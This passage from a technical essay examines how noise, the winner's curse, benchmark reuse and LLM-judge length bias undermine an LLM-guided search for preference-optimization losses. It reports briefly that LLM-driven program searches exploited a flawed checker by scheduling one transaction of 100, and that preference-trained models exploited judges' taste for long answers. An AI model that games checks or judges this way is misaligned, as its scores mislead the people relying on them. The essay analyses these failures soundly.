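| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | Not at all | 7.888 |
| DPO, official Zephyr 7B Gemma | Not at all | 7.810 |
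| Logistic loss with decaying weights | One pair in every two counts 10% less | 7.872 |
| Logistic loss with a margin | βρ is lower by 0.005 | 7.709 |

The code for the decaying weights also roughly halves the whole loss, but the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant factor of this kind.

If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. A single observed difference d therefore gives an estimate of d/√2. The two DPO models differ by 0.078, which gives 0.055. DPO and the margin loss differ by 0.178, which gives 0.126. Taking all four scores together gives 0.08. (These estimates, and the others in this section that build on them, are computed from the published scores.)

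Four scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the usual 95% interval around 0.08 runs from about 0.05 to 0.30. The official DPO model may have come from slightly different software, which would make the noise look larger than it was, and the margin loss attracts attention because its score is so odd. But the log contains a more striking pair in PADLL, which scored 7.941, and a version with a margin of 0.2, which scored 7.613. That version halves the weight of preference pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2, which includes every pair at the first step but probably few of them later on. The change is too large to treat the two losses as copies, but if they were, the standard deviation would be 0.23.

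With a standard deviation of 0.08, the MT-Bench scores of two models trained with the same loss will differ by more than 0.22 points about one time in twenty. The scores of the seven discovered losses span only 0.078 points, the same as the gap between the two DPO models.

None of these estimates includes the noise from the choice of questions, because every model answered the same 80 questions. Repeating the runs could show that one loss does better on these questions, but not that it would do better on others.

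AlpacaEval 2.0 has the same problem, even with ten times as many questions. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the length-controlled win rates of the two DPO models differ by 1.9 points, almost as much as DiscoPOP's lead over the weaker one. Against the starting model, they differ by 3.5 points. The published standard errors imply an error of about 0.5 for that difference, so two models trained with the same loss are almost seven standard errors apart. Either the two training runs differed in some unreported way, or the variation between runs is much larger than the standard errors, which don't include it. Either way, we cannot attribute a difference of two or three points to the loss.

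### The best of a hundred scores

Noise does more harm in a search than in a single comparison, because of the winner's curse. Its size has an exact formula in a simple case. Suppose that n losses are all equally good, with true score μ, and that each measured score is μ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The chance that all n scores are below x is Φ((x − μ)/s)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. From this, the expected value of the highest score is

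E[best] = μ + c(n) · s, where c(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

and φ is the normal density. The factor c(n) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. It grows slowly, but most of the damage comes early.

Among 100 equally good losses, luck alone would put the highest score 0.14 points above the true value if s is 0.055, and 0.32 points above it if s is 0.126. The largest lead over DPO in the search was 0.09 points.

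The comparison is not quite fair, because the hundred losses were clearly not equally good. Some were much worse than DPO, and a loss that is a full point behind will not win by luck. A better question is how many losses as good as DPO would be enough to produce the winning score by chance. The four near-copies of DPO average 7.82, and DBAQL's 7.978 is about two standard deviations above that, which is the expected best score among about 25 equally good losses. Five of the 14 scored losses in the published log were above 7.8, so it is plausible that 25 of the hundred were as good as DPO. The search's top score is therefore about what one would expect if a quarter of the losses were as good as DPO and none were better. Some may have been better, but the scores are not evidence that any were.

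The same effect appears whenever people can pick the best of several noisy scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of their own Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores were as noisy as those of the two copies, the best would score about 24 points too high on average.

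Singh and colleagues' simulations show larger gains, though the paper is inconsistent about them. A summary box gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Gains of that size must come partly from real differences between the simulated versions. A company that tests 20 versions and releases one that is truly better has improved its product, even if the comparison with rivals who could test only one is unfair. Only the part due to luck disappears when someone measures the model again. (Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

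The distinction also applies to a loss search. When the candidates really do differ, with a standard deviation of t in their true scores, the best estimate of a loss's true score is

μ + [t² / (t² + s²)] · (measured score − μ)

where μ is now the average over all the candidates. If the real differences are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead over the average is real. If they are half as large, a fifth is. Picking the top scorer is then still better than picking at random, and with equally noisy scores it is the best available choice. The mistake is to treat its score as a measurement of how good it is.

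### How many runs would be enough

The remedy is to train and score each loss several times. To detect a true difference δ between the averages of two losses, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, each loss needs about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ² ≈ 15.7 · s² / δ²

runs. The numbers below use δ = 0.09, the lead of DBAQL over DPO, and δ = 0.028, the lead of DiscoPOP:

| Standard deviation of one score | Expected luck in the best of 100 | Runs per loss to detect 0.09 | Runs per loss to detect 0.028 |
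|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.14 | 6 | about 60 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 13 | about 130 |
| 0.126 | 0.32 | 31 | about 320 |

The formula assumes that the standard deviation is known, so the smallest numbers should be slightly higher. It also assumes that someone chose the two losses before seeing any scores. Testing a hundred losses against DPO with the same overall risk of a false alarm requires a stricter threshold for each test, so the 6 to 31 runs become 14 to 74.

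Most candidates can be ruled out after one run, so a search doesn't need to run them all that often. It could train every loss once and then repeat only the leaders. Thirteen new runs each for DPO and the seven discovered losses would come to 104 runs, or about 416 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the original search used. The new scores would have to replace the old ones rather than be averaged with them, because the old scores were used to choose the shortlist.

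If most of the noise in MT-Bench scores comes from the answers and the grading, it would be enough to have the same trained models answer the questions again, which would take less compute than retraining them. If most of it comes from the training seed, the models have to be retrained. Lu and colleagues' published scores can't separate these two sources of noise, but a small pilot study with a few training runs and a few sets of answers from each would show which kind of repetition is needed.

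### Using the same questions again and again

Repeated runs don't correct for reusing the same test throughout the search. GPT-4's later proposals depended on how earlier ones had scored on the same 80 MT-Bench questions. Over many rounds, such a search can start to favour losses that raise scores on those questions without improving performance on the broader task.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and adjust them to the public leaderboard. Their method, described in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), limits what the leaderboard reveals. The leaderboard starts with an error of 1, the worst possible. The organiser measures each new entry's error on the hidden test data. If it is lower than the best error so far by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows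 the new error. Otherwise, it shows the old one again. Teams can't exploit tiny chance improvements because they never see them.

If Lu and colleagues had started the Ladder at DPO's score of 7.8875, with a step of 0.1, no loss in the results table would have counted as an improvement, and DPO would have remained the best at the end of the search. That would have prevented some of the false conclusions GPT-4 drew from small differences in score. But GPT-4 would also have received less useful information, because the feedback would have been "no improvement" both for a loss that scored 7.87 and for one that scored 6.4.

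The theoretical guarantees require far more test examples than MT-Bench's 80. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder leaderboard needs on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep its error within ε when a participant has M accounts. A difference of 0.09 is 1% of MT-Bench's nine-point scale, so ε is 0.01, and with one account the formula gives about a million examples. This guarantee covers the worst possible participant, so an ordinary search would need fewer.

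Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Science* in 2015. Their method returns the training result when it roughly agrees with the test result, and otherwise returns the test result with random noise added. A loss search could similarly use two sets of questions, one for everyday scoring and one for occasional checks.

In the search by Lu and colleagues, reusing the same questions was probably a smaller problem than the winner's curse. GPT-4 saw only total scores, and a loss function influences a model's answer to a particular question only very indirectly. A hundred totals don't carry enough information to tailor a loss to 80 questions, though they are enough to find one that scored well by luck. A longer search, or one that showed its proposer the judge's comments, would leave more room for errors from reuse.

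### Whether later benchmarks do better

Models trained with different preference losses get similar MT-Bench scores. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the loss of that name, reports "poor separability across different methods" and suggests that minor differences may be random. It attributes this to the small number of questions and to grading each answer once, on its own.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024), for example, compares more than a dozen methods for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had preference training. No method beat the starting model's 8.3 in either of the paper's two set-ups, and in one of them every method scored between 7.9 and 8.3. The paper says that its own method consistently outperforms the others, but in that set-up it scored 8.2, behind DPO's 8.3. With a less thoroughly trained base model, scores in the same set-up ranged more widely, from 6.2 to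 7.1. So MT-Bench scores do differ between losses when the model has plenty of room to improve. Zephyr 7B Gemma scored around 7.9, closer to the range where the Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores bunched together.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced Arena-Hard, turned this complaint into a measurement. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's score by resampling the judge's verdicts, and counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. They call the share of such pairs separability. For 20 leading models of early 2024, it was:

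| Benchmark | Separability | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 83.2% | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 0.93 |

MT-Bench could confidently separate 43 of the 190 possible pairs, and Arena-Hard 166 (computed from the percentages). Their rank correlations are almost the same, so the high correlations that people quote in favour of MT-Bench are little evidence of how well it separates close candidates.

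Separability is a fairly strict measure. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant, and the method ignores the precision gained by having all the models answer the same questions. Separability also depends on which models are in the set. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), Arena-Hard separates 80% of pairs and AlpacaEval 2.0 only 73%. Neither paper tested a set of models that differed only in their loss, for which the figures would surely be lower. Resampling verdicts also doesn't capture variation from the training seed, which is why two DPO models could score 3.5 points apart on AlpacaEval despite its better separability.

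### Error bars for judges

Several recent papers recommend reporting judge scores with a margin of error. Ayyagari recommends grading the same answers at least five times, reporting results from more than one judge, and stating which neighbouring leaderboard positions are statistically distinguishable. With Gemini as the judge, between four and six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were not statistically distinguishable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would not solve the problem.

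*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reaches a similar conclusion from a different test. GPT-4o mini graded 200 examples per task ten times. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The paper advises readers to think in broad tiers rather than exact ranks.

A judge can also make consistent errors, which repetition can't fix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction based on a calibration set, with accompanying confidence intervals. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time will then score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can work backwards from 55% to the true 50%.

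A correction like this would not change which loss wins a search if the judge has the same error rates for every candidate. In the example, every true score p becomes 0.2 + 0.7p, which preserves the order and shrinks each difference by 30%. The order changes only if the judge favors the answers from some losses, for example because they are longer.

These proposals improve the measurement of a finished model. They don't address the largest gap in the evidence for a search, which is that one trained model is only a single sample of what a loss produces. Grading a single DPO model five times would have given a tight interval around either 7.888 or 7.810, depending on which of the two models was graded.

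### Evaluating the search itself

Testing whether GPT-4 is a good way to find losses is separate from testing the losses themselves, and it requires repeating the whole search. Lu and colleagues plot two runs of the language-model search but don't compare them with another method. They tested variations of the procedure three times each, but only in the small search for image-classification losses.

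*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It compares OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, three methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. Each method ran 40 times on each of five tasks, including scheduling and geometry problems, with 200 proposals per run. GPT-5 mini wrote all the proposals.

The ranking of the methods depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX had the worst expected score from one run and the best from 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. On a task about serving language models, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve were nearly tied after one run, but AdaEvolve was clearly ahead after 40. Extra proposals within a run often helped less than extra runs. In one case the best use of the full budget was 32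 runs of 60 proposals each, although each run could have had up to 200.

The rankings after one run and after 40 runs measure different things, so the second does not simply correct the first. Taking the best of many runs favors a method whose results vary widely, while a single run favors a dependable one. Someone who can do only one run should care about dependability. Papers need to report how many runs they used, because the ranking changes with that number.

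Most of these tasks had exact scores, so the top-scoring program of 40 was the best of the 40. On the one task with random workloads, Oved and colleagues rescored each run's best program so that its result wouldn't depend on a single lucky draw. A search that relies on a judge needs this rescoring even more. Without it, additional runs would turn up losses that scored higher by luck along with better ones, and the method with the noisiest results would look the strongest.

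More runs also exposed a flaw in one of the scoring programs. The task was to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the checker didn't check that a schedule included all of them. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this. The best program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of its three workloads. Only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last.

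## How much of a judge's score comes from length and style?

All the models in the loss search beat their common starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, but correcting for answer length removes roughly half or more of that advantage. MT-Bench, the benchmark used to rank the losses, has no such correction. Its grading prompt lists depth and level of detail among the factors to consider, and both usually take more words.

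### How a judge's bias reaches the loss

A judge that overrates long answers does no harm to a ranking if every candidate's answers are equally long, because all the scores rise by the same amount. The ranking changes when some losses lengthen answers more than others. In the simplest case, the score of a loss is

score = quality + b · length + noise

where b is the bonus that the judge gives for each unit of extra length. The search keeps the loss with the highest total, wherever the total came from. Suppose the judge adds 0.05 points on MT-Bench when answers are 10% longer. A loss that lengthens answers by 20% then gains 0.10 points, which is more than the largest lead over DPO in the search.

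Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but doesn't remove the length bonus. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 losses whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, whose length bonus also varies by 0.05, and whose scores carry noise of 0.08, all independent. The best score will be about 0.27 points above the average, with 0.15 from noise, 0.06 from quality and 0.06 from length. Averaging over many runs removes the noise and shrinks the winner's lead to 0.18, with 0.09 from quality and 0.09 from length. The search therefore gets better at finding good losses, but it also gets better, by the same amount, at finding losses that earn a length bonus.

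The same reasoning applies to headings, bullet points, a confident tone or any other trait that raises a judge's score and appears more often with some losses than with others.

### Why some losses lengthen answers

Length affects the DPO loss through the log probability of an answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss has no separate term for length. Suppose a chosen answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and training raises the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen answer's log probability rises by 3 and the rejected one's by 1, so ρ rises by 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

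The gradient is also a sum over tokens. *SimPO* points out that longer answers therefore receive larger updates under DPO and can dominate training. The SimPO loss divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the answer:

log(1 + exp(−[β · log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β · log π(rejected)/|rejected| − γ]))

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the two answers, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer has to win. In the example, both averages rise by 0.01, so their difference stays the same.

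To test the division, *SimPO* compares models trained with and without it, starting from two versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. One version had only learned to imitate good answers, and the other was a finished chat model. Without the division, the trained models wrote long, repetitive text:

| Starting model | Version of the loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo |
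|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | With division | 21.5 | 20.8 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Imitation only | Without | 11.9 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Chat model | With division | 32.1 | 34.8 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat model | Without | 19.1 | 19.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell too, so its judge did not favor this kind of padding. But on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the scores were the same with and without the division. A search could not have identified the better loss from those scores.

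DPO does not divide an answer's log probability by its length, but it does compare that probability with the reference model's for the same answer, which partly offsets the effect of length. *SimPO* reports the rank correlation between average log probability and answer length on unseen data, which was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO's higher correlation did not make its answers longer than SimPO's, though. SimPO's were up to 26% longer on AlpacaEval, and no method produced the longest answers in every set-up. The formula of a loss is therefore a poor guide to how long a trained model's answers will be.

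The preference data explain little of the increase in length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the TL;DR summaries. But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

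Park and colleagues traced this preference for length to the score that a DPO model implicitly gives an answer, β · log(π/π_ref). That score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the model's own answers. The preference thus appeared mainly on text unlike the training data, so testing the model on unseen pairs from the same data would not have revealed it.

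Answers also grew longer as β got smaller, because a small β lets the model move further from its reference. Even simple losses of the form f(βρ) can therefore produce answers of different lengths at the same β, since some keep the model closer to its reference than others.

The remedy that Park and colleagues derived is a penalty of α per token in the reward, which turns the loss into

f(βρ + α · (|chosen| − |rejected|))

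With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside the brackets. At the start of training, this cuts DPO's push on the pair from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.62. With a GPT-4 judge, models trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than standard DPO models whose answers had the same average length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead separates the preference for length from the rest of the likelihood, and reports better results from answers 10 to 40% shorter.

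Training length can also affect which loss wins. In one dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data and then stopped improving. By that point, its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The model with the length penalty improved steadily, and after two passes it had a higher win rate than standard DPO, with answers almost half as long. A search that trains each candidate only briefly, as Lu and colleagues did with about 110 updates, could therefore select a loss that lengthens answers quickly over one that would eventually perform better.

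Their search could not have found either correction, because the candidate losses received only log probabilities and no token counts.

### What a judge credits when training targets only length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much apparent progress can come from length. They trained Llama 7B models on three datasets, using reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of DPO. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers in the same 20-token length band before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from StackExchange.

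Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length L, and nothing in it depends on what the answer says. For comparison, they also took the starting model, sampled eight answers to each question and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with ordinary answers from the starting model. The win rates were as follows, with average lengths in tokens in brackets:

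| Dataset | Trained with reward model | Trained for length only | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| StackExchange | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

Training for length produced win rates about as high as training with a model of human preferences. A search using only these win rates could not have distinguished which of the two methods had improved quality.

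In the last column, the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD had more tokens than the answers from length training but did much worse. Length training must therefore have changed something besides the word count. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach its target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers grew longer. The judges seem to have rewarded extra detail and given little credit for extra words without it.

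### The length-controlled win rate

To correct AlpacaEval's win rates for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts, then remove the part that depends on length. For instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers tested model m to baseline b is

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where σ is the sigmoid function from DiscoPOP's formula. The three parts are:

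- **Model, θ_m − θ_b.** This is how much better or worse the tested model does in general, whatever the instruction.
- **Length, φ · tanh(Δ/s).** Δ is the length of the tested answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96.
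- **Instruction, (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect different models differently.

The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all 805 instructions with the length part set to zero, multiplied by 100. In a hypothetical example, the model part is −1.5, φ is 0.8, the instruction part is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length part is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted probability is σ(−0.89), or 29%. Without the length part, it is σ(−1.5), or 18%.

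Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change older scores. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

They tested the correction by asking the same models for answers that were either as concise or as detailed as possible:

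| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate. Length control removed most of this effect for GPT-4 Turbo and almost all of it for Mixtral. It also reduced the standard deviation between prompts, including the standard prompt, from 25% to 10% relative to the size of the scores.

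For some models, the effect is still large after the correction. Claude 2.1's score varies by 12 points, compared with 15 before the correction. With standard prompts, it scores 25.3% and the June 2023 GPT-4 scores 30.2%. If only Claude is asked for detail, the two score about the same. Some of this variation may be deserved, because a very concise answer can leave out useful information. But losses in a search often differ by only two or three points, so even selecting by the length-controlled score could favor a loss mainly because it encourages detail.

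The correction affected preference-trained models most. On the March 2024 leaderboard, Snorkel's open Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. A model trained with KTO fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

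### What the correction leaves out

The regression adjusts only for length. If a loss makes a model put headings and bullet points in every answer, and the judge likes them, the regression attributes the gain to θ, the model term, and it counts as quality. Dubois and colleagues note that judges are also known to favour lists and their own answers, and suggest adding terms to the regression for these biases. Someone would have to identify and measure each trait to do this. A search that optimises a length-controlled score would still reward any trait the judge likes that has no term in the regression.

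A developer can also game the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are good and about as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers lose and the long ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well with answers of equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

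Training with a preference loss is unlikely to produce this trick, but the attack exposes a more ordinary weakness in the regression. The regression estimates φ from whatever differences in length occur between the model's answers and the baseline's. If a model writes longer answers when it has more relevant information to give, the regression cannot fully separate the value of that information from the effect of length.

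Length control also shrinks the standard errors, but it doesn't make the training runs more repeatable. In Lu and colleagues' comparisons with the starting model, the errors fall from about 1.3 points to 0.3 or 0.4 because the length-controlled score averages a regression's predictions, which vary less than the judge's verdicts.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects reward models for length bias without assuming a particular curve such as tanh. It estimates the bias as the average reward of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. This improved the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests how well they pick the better answer. Like the regression, it can also remove real quality that correlates with length.

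### Length in the search's own results

The AlpacaEval figures published by Lu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much length mattered in their search. Length control lowers every loss's win rate against the starting model by 12 to 18 points, as one would expect if preference training had made the answers longer. DPO's advantage over an even 50% falls from 28.7 points to 13.3, DiscoPOP's from 29.3 to 15.2, and DBAQL's from 22.1 to 4.4. Length control thus removes between 48% (DiscoPOP) and 80% (DBAQL) of a loss's advantage (these and the other comparisons below are computed from the published win rates).

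Against GPT-4 Turbo, the same correction raises every win rate, probably because GPT-4 Turbo writes longer answers than any of these models. So a corrected score above the raw one doesn't prove that a loss avoids exploiting length. *SimPO* makes this argument, saying that its loss consistently has a higher length-controlled win rate than raw win rate. But in its own results for the Mistral chat model, the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%.

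DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score and lost the most points to length control. Across all seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between the MT-Bench score and the number of points lost to length control, measured against the starting model, is 0.96. This is consistent with MT-Bench having favoured losses that lengthen answers.

However, this evidence is weak. The correlation falls to 0.17 when the human-designed losses and the official DPO model are included, because KTO had the lowest MT-Bench score and still lost 16 points. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the correlation across the seven losses is 0.45. The points lost are also an indirect measure of length, since they depend on how strongly the judge reacted to it.

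PFL lost the fewest points to length control. This fits the findings of Park and colleagues about β, since PFL leaves out β and so behaves as if β were 20 times larger.

Correcting for length also changes which loss a search would pick as the single winner. Against the starting model, PADLL has the highest raw win rate, 1.8 points above DiscoPOP. With length control, DiscoPOP is first, 1.0 point above PADLL. Either gap could be due to variation between training runs.

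A similar correction for MT-Bench would have taken little work, because the length of every graded answer was easy to count. A regression of the grades on length, with separate terms for each question and each loss, could have estimated the judge's bonus for longer answers. Subtracting that estimate would have corrected the scores before GPT-4 received them.

### When length control changes the winner

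The results of Alfano and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. They developed TA-MPO (temporally-aware mirror preference optimization) from experiments on simulated control tasks, then tried it on language models. TA-MPO begins by training the model to imitate the chosen answers and gradually shifts to a preference loss. Its three versions differ in the timing of the shift. The judge was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the baseline was GPT-4, so the win rates are not comparable with those in the search.

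With Gemma 7B and the same preference pairs that Lu and colleagues used, the win rates in per cent were:

| Method | Raw | Rank | Length-controlled | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-MPO (3) | 35.4 | 1 | 29.1 | 2 |
| SimPO | 32.5 | 2 | 25.8 | 3 |
| TA-MPO (1) | 31.5 | 3 | 25.0 | 4 |
| DPO | 30.7 | 4 | 31.0 | 1 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 5 | 21.9 | 6 |
| TA-MPO (2) | 27.8 | 6 | 23.2 | 5 |
| ORPO | 27.4 | 7 | 21.5 | 7 |

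(CPO, contrastive preference optimization, and ORPO, odds ratio preference optimization, are losses that include an imitation term throughout training.)

A search that ranked these methods by raw win rate would keep TA-MPO (3) and place DPO fourth, but DPO comes first by length-controlled win rate. The length correction hardly changes DPO's score and lowers every other method's by between 4.6 and 7.0 points, probably because those methods produced longer answers than GPT-4 did.

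SimPO and DPO make the fairest comparison because both models had three passes of imitation training followed by one pass of preference training at the same low learning rate. SimPO's raw lead of 1.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3, so the raw scores don't separate the two losses. With length control, DPO leads by 5.2 points, which is more than the 3.5 points by which two DPO models differed in the search, though one training run per loss is weak evidence. DPO's length-controlled lead over TA-MPO (3) is only 1.9 points, which could easily come from variation between training runs. All of TA-MPO's training also used a learning rate 100 times that of DPO's preference stage, so the loss is not the only difference between them.

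SimPO has a built-in correction for length, so it is odd that it lost so much more than DPO. Either the correction worked less well with these settings or other parts of the training mattered more. A possible explanation for TA-MPO is that its preference term, which is based on SimPO's, has no division by length as printed. Leaving the division out could not have made a difference on the simulated tasks, where every example in the preference data had 1,000 steps, but answers from a language model vary in length.

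On other combinations of model and data, the correction made less difference. With Gemma and a second preference dataset, TA-MPO (3) beat DPO by 33.8% to 32.8% with the correction and 39.4% to 37.9% without it. With Mistral 7B, the correction cut TA-MPO (3)'s lead over DPO from 8.8 points to 1.1, and moved TA-MPO (2) from 3.8 points ahead of DPO to 1.8 behind. Alfano and colleagues report both kinds of win rate and say that TA-MPO (3) has the highest corrected rate in two of the three cases. Its advantage would look much larger and more reliable from the raw scores alone.

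*SimPO* reports a similar reversal, and here the difference in length is known. With the Mistral chat model, CPO beats DPO on raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, but loses with length control, 23.8% to 26.8%. CPO also has the highest Arena-Hard score in that set-up, 22.6% compared with 21.0% for SimPO and 16.3% for DPO. Its answers are on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and the paper suggests that Arena-Hard may favour them because its scoring has no length penalty.

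### When length and structure are worth having

People often prefer a longer answer for good reasons. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal, because a longer answer can be more informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into two parts. "Desirability" covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass. If so, a judge that favours a longer answer is often responding to its content, and fully correcting for length would discard part of what users wanted.

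Formatting raises the same problem. *SimPO* compares two answers to a question about how to tell whether someone is really interested in a conversation. The DPO model gave a long series of bullet points, while the SimPO model grouped the signs into categories and added suggestions. The paper describes the second answer as easier to read, and many people would agree. For a question about what language people speak in Argentina, the paper rates a detailed, formatted answer above a very brief one. A user who only wanted the name of the language might disagree.

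AlpacaEval's designers originally left length and style uncorrected because, as Dubois and colleagues explain, human raters had shown similar preferences on the data they analysed. The problem became serious once developers used the benchmark as a leaderboard, because models could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people. A loss search automatically puts the same kind of pressure on a judge a hundred times.

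Removing the AlpacaEval judge's length bonus raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's users are free to reward long answers, and the ranking used for comparison was not adjusted for length, so the correlation should have fallen if the judge valued length just as much as those users. The increase suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the users did, but the p-value for the increase is 0.07, so Dubois and colleagues go too far when they call it significant.

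Gains that survive length control can also show up in human votes. When *SimPO* applied its loss to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model that Google had already trained, the length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the model moved from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. Its answers were also about 17% longer, which may be part of why voters preferred the new model.

No single length correction is right for every use, since an assistant that explains medical results should probably give longer answers than one that looks up train times. Researchers can still guard against rewarding length by accident by reporting each model's average answer length with its raw and length-corrected win rates, and treating a loss that leads only on the raw win rate as unproven. They can also add a sentence to the DPO model's prompt asking for more detailed answers, then score it again. If it then scores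 as well as the model trained with the new loss, there is little reason to adopt that loss.

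## Does selecting losses by a judge's score overfit to that judge?

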